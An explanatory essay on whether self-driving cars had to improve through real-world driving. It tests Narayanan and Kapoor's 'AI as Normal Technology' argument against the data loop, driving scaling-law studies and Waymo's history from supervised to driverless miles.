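# Self-driving cars as a test of whether AI capability depends on deployment

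## What does it mean to say that self-driving had to mature on the road?

A self-driving car uses software instead of a human driver to steer, brake and pick a path through traffic. American research teams raced early versions across the Mojave Desert in 2004, but the public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until more than sixteen years later. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about why it took so long. The answer matters for predicting how quickly AI could take over other work where mistakes have serious consequences.

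In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. As an example, they compare self-driving with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Driving software, they write, improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software again. By their account, this took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because safety limited how much each round of the loop could expand on the last. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan summarizes the point as adoption limiting the speed of innovation.

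If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, driving is a deployment-gated capability, meaning an ability that cannot improve past some point unless people use the system in the real world. A team can get a car around a test track without using public roads, so the claim has to be about the later progress from a car that drives well most of the time to one that its makers can let drive unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of methods, such as a new kind of neural network, from what they call innovation, which is building applications with those methods. They use driving as an example of a limit on the speed of innovation, so a better learning method could arrive suddenly without refuting them.

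### The comparison with chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The program began with random moves. In each position, it searched through 800 simulated continuations before choosing a move. When the game ended, the rules determined whether the result was a win, a draw or a loss. Training then adjusted the neural network to predict that result and to favour the moves that the search had favoured. The improved network played the next games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train on them. After four hours, the program was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess engine. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games, or roughly 1,350 a second.

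DeepMind could do this because it had given AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, from which the program could work out exactly what position would follow any move and who had won at the end. No set of rules specifies what a cyclist will do next, and mistakes on the road can injure people, unlike losses at chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to applications that "cannot easily be simulated and in which errors are costly". The argument needs both conditions. With an exact traffic simulator, a developer could let the software crash a million times on a computer. If real crashes did no harm, the developer could skip the simulator and put a million untrained cars on the road. The developer has to proceed in steps only when neither option is available, and the size of the steps then matters a great deal.

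As an invented example, suppose the software becomes good enough only once a round of driving reaches 100 million miles, the first round covers 1,000 miles, and each round of driving, retraining and checking takes 18 months. If each round can safely be three times the size of the last, the developer needs between ten and eleven increases, which take about 16 years. If each round could be ten times the size of the last, the developer would need five increases, which take seven and a half years.

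The contrast between hours and decades is weaker than it looks because the two figures measure different things. Nine hours is the length of one training run with a finished algorithm. Two decades is the length of a whole field's effort, including the years engineers spent working out which sensors and learning methods to use. Counted that way, chess took decades too. Silver and colleagues trace computer chess back to Babbage and Turing, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997, twenty years before AlphaZero. The comparison still supports a narrower claim, that once a good method existed, chess needed no further contact with the outside world, whereas driving (on this view) did. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes even this. It objects that teenagers learn to drive in months, and attributes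 the machines' slowness to poor data efficiency, meaning that they learn little from a given amount of experience.

### What the software has to do

A driving system has three main jobs. Sensing turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of the objects around the car and how they are moving. Prediction estimates what each of those objects will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed based on those estimates. Some developers train a single neural network to do all three. The analogy with chess is weakest for prediction. A chess program can learn well by playing against a copy of itself, but a driving system has to predict human drivers, who break rules, misjudge gaps and react to the self-driving car.

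Developers distinguish supervised miles from driverless miles. During supervised miles, the software drives while a human watches and must be ready to take over. Driverless miles have no human supervising from inside the car; Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, calls them "rider-only", and Tesla calls them "unsupervised". Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) adds the condition that no human driver controls the car remotely. Alert supervisors prevent crashes that would have exposed faults in the software, so a supervised fleet's crash record partly reflects how well its supervisors intervene.

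Every driverless system is limited to an operating domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather in which it may drive. Developers usually widen this domain piece by piece. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company began service in Dallas in February 2026 for people on an interest list and opened it to everyone on 4 August. The service did not yet include freeways, where Waymo planned to test without a human driver as the last step before carrying passengers there.

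Every domain has edge cases, rare situations that the developers did not foresee or that barely appear in the training data. Prospect magazine, explaining Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, gave the example of a box falling off a lorry ahead. Edge cases account for much of the capability-reliability gap, the difference between doing a task in a demonstration and doing it reliably enough to work unsupervised.

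AI software agents also show a gap between capability and reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models as agents on two benchmarks. They scored separately whether the models behaved the same way on repeated runs, coped with small changes in conditions, and predicted when they were likely to fail. Recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They left safety out of the overall score because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time may do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, and the same problem applies to self-driving cars. The experiment measured finished models, so it is evidence that the gap exists, but it doesn't test whether real-world use closes it.

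### From the desert to fourteen cities

No vehicle finished the *Grand Challenge*, a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held on 13 March 2004. On 8 October 2005 five teams completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. In the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007, DARPA put 11 robot cars on the streets of a former air base with 30 cars driven by professionals, and six of the robot cars finished. Google began its project in 2009. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles an hour, which Waymo (2020) describes as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. Waymo started an early rider programme around Phoenix in 2017. The first rides there without safety drivers took place in the summer of 2019, for a few hundred customers under non-disclosure agreements, according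 to Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Driverless rides in Phoenix opened to the general public on 8 October 2020. At the start of September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 US cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*; Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

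How long self-driving took to mature depends on the start and end points chosen. The first public driverless service opened sixteen and a half years after the first DARPA race and eleven years after Google's project began. "Over two decades" is accurate only if the endpoint is service in many cities.

The period after 2007 is probably the most informative. The cars in that year's Urban Challenge could already merge, park and take their turn at junctions, but they did so for several hours on closed roads, each followed by a chase vehicle with an emergency stop control. It took another thirteen years for cars to carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

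### Four roles of road miles

A developer can use a mile of driving in four ways, and the claim that self-driving "had to mature on the road" means something different for each.

The most obvious role of driving on the road is to supply training data. The cars record what their sensors detect and what other road users do next, and engineers train the software on the recordings. Both the volume and the variety of the data matter, since another quiet mile on a familiar street adds little.

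Driving on public roads also reveals unforeseen situations. This differs from supplying data because a single occurrence may be enough. Once engineers know a situation exists, they can stage it on a test track or build it into a simulator. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, describes how Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and kept honking at one another. Engineers probably would not have anticipated this before a fleet of the cars was sharing a parking lot.

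Other surprises are less excusable. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, relays a *Road & Track* report that Waymo was recalling about 4,000 cars. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs or between cones into freeway construction zones, six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in San Francisco in May. Sullivan objects that construction is common on highways. He has a point, and it weakens the argument for road testing. Driving on public roads did reveal the fault, but a developer could have looked for it with a few cones on a test track.

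A third use of miles is proving safety. Serious crashes are rare per mile even among human drivers, so a developer needs a long record to show that its fleet has fewer. The software need not improve while the record builds up. Changing it can even weaken the evidence, because the older miles were driven by a version no longer on the road.

Finally, miles on the road help a company persuade regulators, city officials and riders to let it expand. On 21 August, less than two weeks before Waymo opened to the public in San Diego, Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that the company had its final approval. Regulators can also take permission away. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, fell behind Waymo.

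| Role of road miles | What a shortage of miles limits | What might stand in for the miles |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying training data | The capability itself | Simulated driving, or software that learns more from less |
| Revealing unforeseen situations | The capability itself | Simulation, test tracks, engineers' foresight |
| Proving safety | Use of the capability | Other evidence that regulators and the public accept |
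| Earning permission to expand | Use of the capability | A change in the law or in public trust |

The slow timetable of self-driving cannot on its own show that driving ability depended on deployment. If Google had obtained a flawless driving program in 2009, it would have needed no training data and had no faults to discover. It would still have had to convince itself, regulators and the public that the program was flawless. The sensible way to do that would have been to run a few cars with safety drivers, then a few without, then a service in one city, then in several. From the outside, this might have looked a lot like what happened.

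The roles interact, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on this. A developer that lacks proof or permission can put only a small fleet on the road, and a small fleet collects little data and encounters few unexpected situations. This limits the software's capability only if the software needs that data and those encounters. If it could get them elsewhere, the same caution would delay the service without limiting the software's ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write of "external bottlenecks to building and deploying" powerful AI, which covers both cases. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. That broader thesis could be true even if the account of driving as a capability that depends on deployment is false.

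### What would count for and against the claim

The claim that self-driving had to mature on the road gains support if software trained on a fixed set of road data stops improving until it gets data from new kinds of driving. It also gains support if the serious faults found late in development are ones nobody had put into a simulator, or if a system that drives well in one city drives badly in the next until it has driven there for a while.

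Several findings would count against the claim that self-driving had to mature on the road. A newcomer might reach driverless service with a small fraction of its predecessors' miles, although it could also have copied what they learned. A fleet with far more miles than its rivals might still reach driverless service after them, which would suggest that the amount of driving was not what held developers back. There might also have been long periods when the software was ready and the company was only gathering proof or waiting for approval. Those years would then count as a delay in using the technology rather than as time needed to develop it.

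The evidence from simulation is the hardest to interpret. Waymo (2026) says that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and that it uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, to discover some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. Waymo is describing its own tools, and it doesn't report how many faults it finds in simulation and how many on the road. If its account is right, simulation can reveal surprises too, but we still don't know whether anyone could have built a good enough simulator without first driving a great many real miles.

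A chart on which driving quality rises with miles driven is weak evidence that the miles caused the improvement. Computing power and learning methods also improved over those years, and any of the three could be the cause. Better tests hold something fixed, by comparing fleets that use similar methods but have very different mileage, or by following one fleet through a change of method.

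## How does driving on real roads make the system better?

Driving on real roads produces data that help engineers improve a self-driving car's software, and the developer then lets the better software drive more. This cycle is called the data loop. The software on board normally stays the same until engineers release a new version, so what they learn from the road reaches the car only through that release.

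### Around the data loop

The loop begins when a car on the road records what its sensors pick up, what its software planned and what the car then did. Fleets soon have more recordings than they can use. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that collections for vehicles and robots can reach hundreds of millions of hours of clips, and that training on all of them would be inefficient. Some carmakers filter the recordings before they leave the car. Rivian, an American electric vehicle maker, uses a recorder that uploads only "important, interesting events", according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026).

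Engineers then select the moments worth learning from. A human supervisor taking over is an obvious sign, but developers also automate the search. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a group of models called the Critic, some of which search driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes. *World Engine* (2026) describes a method that can find a weakness before the software has driven anywhere. It gives recorded scenes to a trained driving model and flags those in which the model's planned path would have hit something or left the road, even if the person who originally drove the scene had no trouble with it.

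Labelling a recording means adding what the software should have done. This takes almost no work for recordings of competent human driving, because whatever the driver did next serves as the answer. A recording of a mistake lacks the right answer, so someone has to supply it. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a programmed expert took over when the software was heading for trouble, and the researchers recorded the expert's actions as examples to copy. They also wanted the software to respond to danger earlier, but the expert had not yet acted in the moments before a takeover, so they could label those moments only with descriptions in words.

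When the software is retrained on the new examples, it can learn the wrong lesson, or learn a new skill less well after training on an earlier one. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran into both problems in a small version of the whole loop. They took street scenes recorded by real cars and inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, leaving the car between 1.1 and 2 seconds to avoid a collision. They also made a second version of each scene without the pedestrian, and a programmed expert demonstrated the correct driving in both. After each of five rounds of training, they measured how often the software failed at each level of difficulty, then generated more scenes for the levels where it failed most.

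One driving model went from avoiding collisions in 39% of the test scenes to 77%, and another went from 26% to 58%. When the researchers left out the twins, the figure rose to 94%, but only because the software had learned to brake indiscriminately. Earlier training could also make a new skill harder to learn. A model trained only on stop signs learned to stop before the line in 90% of tests. The same model managed 60% if it had trained on pedestrians first, although it largely kept what it had learned about pedestrians. Luo and colleagues mixed recordings of ordinary driving into each round of retraining to help the software keep its existing skills.

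Before releasing a new version, engineers replay old failures to check that it handles them and that the latest fix has not brought back an earlier fault. The collection of replays grows with every round. The scores can become misleading, because engineers who keep choosing the version that scores best on the same scenes end up with software that suits those scenes. Luo and colleagues guarded against this with a second set of tests that they did not use to choose between versions.

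The last step is a staged release, in which a new version goes from simulation to a few cars and then to more of the fleet. *World Engine* took a production system trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving and retrained it on dangerous variations of recorded scenes. In a simulator with over 10,000 scenarios, the collision rate fell by up to 45.5%. The system then drove 200 kilometres on real roads without anyone having to take over. That is a sensible first stage, but 200 kilometres is far too little driving to encounter the rare dangers that the retraining was meant to address. Only a larger release can cover enough distance to encounter them, and it also provides the recordings for the next round of retraining.

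Published research has mostly studied single steps of this loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of ways to improve a driving model after its initial training, finds that researchers are only beginning to use signals from deployed cars. The companies with fleets have probably gone further than the literature shows.

Road miles might help engineers both find failures and correct them. Luo and colleagues had no fleet, and their result suggests that once engineers have identified a failure, they can sometimes correct much of it without more driving. On a full-sized car, their better model passed a hidden pedestrian safely in four runs out of five, compared with one in five before the extra training. Five runs is very few, but the improvement is encouraging. However, the researchers had to choose the hidden pedestrian scenario themselves, whereas a fleet can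 encounter problems that nobody has thought to test.

### Why each round teaches less

Most driving is uneventful. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes recordings that the chip company NVIDIA collected in more than ten countries. Keeping to a lane made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. Software that already keeps to a lane reliably can learn little more from that 91.8%.

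The remaining faults involve situations that a fleet rarely encounters. If one such situation occurs once every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a year will encounter it about once a decade, while a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

| The situation occurs once in | Fleet driving 1 million miles a year | Fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
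|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | Every five weeks | Every four hours |
| 10 million miles | Every 10 years | Every two and a half weeks |
| 1 billion miles | Every 1,000 years | Every five years |

These are averages, so actual times will vary. If the encounters are independent, the small fleet has about a 10% chance of meeting the one-in-10-million situation in a given year, while the large fleet has a 95% chance of meeting it within seven and a half weeks. Engineers will usually want several examples for training. Collecting 20 would take the large fleet about a year and the small fleet about 200 years.

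A simple model shows how quickly the returns diminish. In this model, each tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of kinds of fault, so as many occur once in 10,000 to 100,000 miles as once in 100,000 to 1 million. Engineers permanently fix every fault as soon as the fleet encounters it. After *N* miles, the fleet will have encountered nearly all the faults that occur much more often than once in *N* miles, and few of the rarer ones. The remaining faults together cause failures at a rate proportional to 1/*N*. Under these assumptions, cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many miles.

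Nobody knows how the real faults are distributed. The model is also pessimistic because it treats each fault as separate, when a better learning method might remove thousands at once. But the model explains why a developer with a good record still wants a much bigger fleet.

Even a huge fleet's recordings contain few of the worst outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers and safety operators who collect the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so almost all the recorded encounters ended safely. Software trained on these recordings gets many examples of drivers braking in time but very few of what happens when they don't. The researchers added videos of real accidents to their training data to fill this gap.

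### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a march of nines in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. Each one cuts the remaining failures by a factor of ten, and in Karpathy's experience, "Every single nine is the same amount of work."

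Someone taking a single ride would have almost no chance of telling software with three nines of reliability from software with five. Suppose a five-mile trip counts as a success if nothing goes seriously wrong. Software with one nine (90%) fails every 50 miles on average, and software with three nines (99.9%) fails every 5,000. Patel put the distance between human drivers' mistakes at about 400,000 miles. Matching that would take roughly five nines (99.999%), or one failure every 500,000 miles. Karpathy recalls a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, after which he thought the technology was very close.

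Karpathy estimates that Tesla went through two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. At that pace, going from one nine to five would take seven to ten years. For comparison, public driverless service in Phoenix began about six years after Karpathy's ride and thirteen years after the Urban Challenge. This rough agreement is weak evidence, because Karpathy was speaking from memory and was unsure how many nines Tesla had achieved.

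Each nine can take the same amount of work, even if it takes ten times as many miles as the last, as in the simple model, if the fleet keeps growing. A fleet that is ten times larger at each stage can drive ten times as many miles in the same period. A fleet that stayed the same size and spent a year on one nine would spend ten years on the next and a century on the one after that. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies most directly here. If safety limits how fast a fleet can grow, and each nine depends on meeting rarer situations on the road, then safety limits how fast the system can gain nines.

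The second condition is the uncertain one. The work in Karpathy's rule could equally be designing better networks, building simulators or writing tests rather than driving, in which case a small fleet would not slow the gains in reliability.

### How performance scales with driving data

Researchers have tried to measure directly how much additional data improves a model. They train many models on different amounts of data and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

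Prediction error fell steadily as the researchers used more computation to train the models. Their best fit was *L* = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *L*<sub>∞</sub>, where *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computation, *b* is a negative number and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that the error approaches. The floor may come from the unpredictability of traffic itself, the limited data, or the simplified description of each scene that the models received.

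The formula relates error to computation and does not give the effect of another million miles alone. The researchers enlarged the model and the data together as computation grew. They found that the best model size grew as *C*<sup>0.63</sup> and the best number of training examples as *C*<sup>0.44</sup>. Ten times the computation therefore called for a model about four times larger and nearly three times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, a language model would be about 50 times larger than a driving model and would train on less data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need so many examples because some kinds of driving appear so rarely.

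Software that predicts human driving well may still drive badly. In an open-loop test, the software sees a recorded scene and proposes a path, which researchers compare with what the human driver did. The car never follows the proposed path, so errors have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the software drives in a simulator, and a small error changes what it sees next. After drifting towards the kerb, it may face a view that no competent human driver ever recorded, and make a bigger error. Baniodeh and colleagues found that scaling also helped in closed-loop tests. They ran 30-second simulations and counted a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. Failures fell along a similar curve as computation increased, though the researchers caution that they did not test a wide enough range to establish a law.

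NVIDIA's results are less encouraging. Naumann and colleagues trained a simple driving model there on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings. They scaled the open-loop error to start at 1 and found that it followed 0.543 + 1.358*h*<sup>−0.396</sup>, where *h* is the number of hours. Improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 more, and 5% would take 273,000 more. The formula implies that even unlimited data would cut that error by less than 7%.

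However, that floor depends on the model as well as the data. A larger network matched the 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours of data. In closed-loop tests on two simulated stretches of highway, performance stopped improving after 256 hours, with the car leaving the road about once a kilometre, and a larger network did not help.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used more than 30,000 hours of driving data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Open-loop error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error would take 40 times as much data. They found no such law in closed-loop tests, where scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips.

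The disagreement about closed-loop driving is hard to settle because these studies used different simulators and Waymo's had by far the most data. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that their comparison was more controlled, because earlier work compared models that differed in many ways at once. But the NVIDIA and Li Auto studies also held the design largely fixed, so this argument is not a reason to dismiss their results. The safest conclusion is that scale can improve closed-loop driving, but that adding recordings to a model that only imitates human drivers may stop helping long before the model drives well.

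Two 2026 papers found a similar slowdown, and the second offers a possible explanation. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes in a simulator. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to imitate recorded drivers and found that its performance leveled off at around 20,000 scenes. They then examined the network's internal activity for its predictions of where other vehicles would go. With more ordinary driving data, the model got better at filtering out irrelevant vehicles, but just before a near-collision it still detected the dangerous one too late. When the researchers corrected its internal prediction, its plan became safer, so the model could often plan around a danger once it had detected it.

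Changing which data the model learns from can help more than adding data. Zheng and colleagues picked two kinds of manoeuvre that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples, which meant adding a few hundred or a few thousand clips, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Error on those manoeuvres fell by 10% to 17%. Dimlioglu and colleagues estimated how quickly each type of recording would stop being useful, then always added clips from the type they expected to help most. They matched the performance of training on all the clips while using 42% fewer. *World Engine* found that retraining on synthetic dangerous scenes improved performance on rare cases more than doubling the ordinary data did, and extrapolated that it would be comparable to using ten times as much ordinary data.

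Training the model to learn more from each recording may also help. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) increased the training data from 700,000 video frames to 70 million. The extra data reduced error by 4% when a model learned only to copy the driver's path, and by 34% when the same model also learned to predict what the camera would record next. The two methods differed much less in path error on a second network, so the size of the benefit depends on the network's design.

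A developer could collect most of the training data in these studies before its software was good enough to drive. Safety drivers drove all 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study by hand, and that total is less than 3% of the 200 million autonomous miles mentioned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A developer can also learn from the traffic around its cars. Baniodeh and colleagues estimated that ten miles of watching another vehicle were as useful for training as two or three miles of a safety driver's own driving.

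Driving with the software in control exposes the situations that the software's own errors create. A large fleet also gives engineers a bigger pool from which to pick rare, valuable clips. Simulation can supply some of both kinds of data, and *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports steady gains from adding simulated data alone.

### Faults that appeared in service

*Lab vs. Life* describes how a sensible feature misfired. Waymo had taught its robotaxis to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them at low speed, which worked well in traffic. But in a San Francisco lot where the cars waited between rides, they were constantly reversing near one another, and their honking kept the neighbours awake until Waymo changed the software in August 2024. A simulation of a few dozen robotaxis sharing a parking lot would have revealed the problem in minutes, but it was hard to think of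 running one because the feature was meant for human drivers on city streets.

School buses are a foreseeable hazard, and American drivers learn that they must stop when one puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo updated its software in November and formally recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the district recorded further violations after the update. A careful designer would have tested the cars around stopped buses from every angle before carrying passengers, and would have done the same for the freeway construction zones that led to Waymo's 2026 recall. The school bus case also shows that encountering a fault many times on the road does not guarantee a quick fix.

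On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions. The software was designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars got through thousands of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service, then changed the software so that the cars take account of widespread power cuts and proceed more decisively.

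A simulation of one car at one dark junction would probably have missed this problem, because the car would have received its answer promptly. Engineers could still have found it by comparing the number of requests in a citywide power cut with the number staff could answer. The precaution had made sense for a small fleet. Like the honking, the fault depended on many robotaxis being in one place, so a few test cars could have driven for years without revealing it.

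## How did Waymo reach driverless service?

Waymo first removed the human driver from a few cars in a small area, then expanded the area and the fleet. It runs its own robotaxis rather than selling self-driving features to car owners. Trained test drivers supervise the cars where the software is new, and remote staff answer questions from the software. In September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles giving over 500,000 rides a week, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). That fleet is small by a carmaker's standards, which makes it practical to fit every car with extra sensors and prepare every city in advance.

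### Sensors and maps

Each car carries cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company uses all three because lidar measures the shape of the surroundings to within millimetres, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with all the sensors than with any of them removed.

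Waymo also gives its cars a detailed map of each area. The software uses the map as an input alongside the sensors, which helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Because the map covers the permanent layout, the onboard computer can focus on changes, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo says the maps also speed up its checks in a new city, so that it can offer driverless service from a rider's first trip.

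Lidar and maps probably both reduce the number of miles the software needs. A car with lidar doesn't have to learn to judge distance from camera images alone, and a car with a map doesn't have to work out the lanes of an unfamiliar junction. But the cars can work only where Waymo has made a map and keeps it up to date.

### Supervised miles, 2009 to 2020

Google's team set out in 2009 to drive 100,000 miles with the software in control and to complete ten 100-mile routes chosen to cover suburbs, freeways and dense city streets. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's chief technology officer, recalled in the company's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019) that the team achieved both goals in a little under two years.

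By November 2017, the software had driven more than 3.5 million miles on public roads in 20 US cities, according to Waymo (2017), almost all of those miles with a test driver at the wheel. That averages only about 8,000 miles a week. According to Consumer Reports, test drivers in California took control 124 times in nearly 636,000 miles in 2016. That is about once every 5,100 miles. If every takeover counts as a failure, the software had reached roughly three of Karpathy's nines for a five-mile trip. Some takeovers were probably precautionary, so the software may have been more reliable than this suggests.

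That November, Waymo started testing some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It expected to invite the public into them "over the next few months", but the first public rides came about 20 months later, in the summer of 2019. Supervised driving continued in the meantime, and Waymo's total on public roads reached 10 million miles in October 2018. Its software was then driving the same distance in simulation every day, according to Waymo (2018).

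Waymo's cars drove about 6 million supervised miles in the Phoenix area in 2019, according to the record published by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues. The cars drove only 65,000 driverless miles there from January 2019 through September 2020, about as far as an average American drives in five years. Those miles were nearly all the driverless experience Waymo had when it opened the service to the public in October 2020.

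Waymo reached public driverless service almost entirely on supervised miles. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which safety limits how fast each round of the data loop can grow, because a company can get more supervised miles by hiring more test drivers. Waymo later drove much more. Around the end of 2021, its fleet was covering about 100,000 miles a week, according to *How Waymo Is Using ML to Build a Scalable, Autonomous ‘Driver’* (Ambrosio, 2022). Most of those miles must have been supervised, because its total driverless mileage was still below 1 million a year later.

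If the software had needed only more driving, Waymo could probably have done much more of it before 2017. Safety may explain why the company waited to remove its test drivers, but it can't alone explain why those drivers covered so few miles.

### Driverless miles, 2020 to 2026

Waymo passed 1 million driverless miles in January 2023. By then, its cars had driven tens of millions of miles in total on public roads, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. The company reported 22 million driverless miles by the end of June 2024 and 127 million by the end of September 2025. The latest total on Waymo's safety data page is 271.3 million, through June 2026.

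| Period | Driverless miles added | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 to January 2023 | 1 million | 3,700 |
| February 2023 to June 2024 | 21 million | 280,000 |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | 105 million | 1.6 million |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 144 million | 3.7 million |

The loop sped up in 2023 and 2024. Between September 2020 and June 2024, the cumulative total of driverless miles grew roughly tenfold every 18 months, which is fast for a process that safety concerns are supposed to slow. More than half of the miles were driven in the last nine months of the record.

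Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* counts 86 million Waymo miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025, based on filings with the state's regulator. Mileage grew by an average of 15% a month, which doubles it every five months. Growth peaked at about 50% a month in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and ended its waiting list in San Francisco.

Mileage rose that month because Waymo let more people ride, not because the software suddenly became 50% better. The mileage curve is therefore a good record of how much Waymo used its software, but only an indirect measure of how well the software drove. The filings are also not a fully independent check, since the figures come from Waymo and the public versions are heavily redacted. They are consistent with the company's own count of more than 170 million driverless miles nationwide by the end of 2025,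 given in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026).

Only 54% of the California miles had a passenger on board. That share matters much less for the data loop than for the business, because a robotaxi records traffic just as well when it is empty.

Waymo's driverless mileage grew at a steady rate in the first half of 2026, although in December 2025 the company had described its driverless data as accumulating at an "exponentially increasing rate". The total rose from about 170 million miles at the end of December to 220 million at the end of March and 271 million at the end of June, or roughly 50 million miles each quarter. The count covers only Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, so it misses the cities that opened in 2026. But Waymo's figure for its whole fleet was also much the same in February and June, at a little over 4 million miles a week. A shortage of cars or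 riders could have kept the rate flat as easily as caution could.

Growth seems to have resumed over the summer. The fleet grew from 3,000 vehicles in February to more than 4,000 in September, and weekly rides rose from over 400,000 to over 500,000. That was still only about half of the million weekly rides that Waymo, in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), had expected to reach by the end of 2026.

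### From many models to a few

Waymo's early software consisted of many specialised parts. One model detected pedestrians, another tracked cars, and another recognised when a traffic light turned green. Engineers could improve each part separately, but Waymo says the collection became impossible to maintain as the service grew.

The first big change came around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to outperform older methods of recognising images. Waymo's engineers worked with Google Brain to use it to recognise pedestrians, and Dolgov recalled that the error rate fell very quickly by a factor of about 100. On Karpathy's scale that would be two more nines for one component, and the gain came from a better method rather than from a hundred times as much driving. By 2019 almost every part of the system used deep learning.

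Waymo has since combined these parts into what it calls the Waymo Foundation Model, a large network that it adapts to several jobs. In October 2024 the company's head of research, Drago Anguelov, still described such a model as an "opportunity" in an article by Waymo (2024). By December 2025 Waymo was presenting it as the basis of its driving software, its simulator and the Critic, the group of models that search for bad driving.

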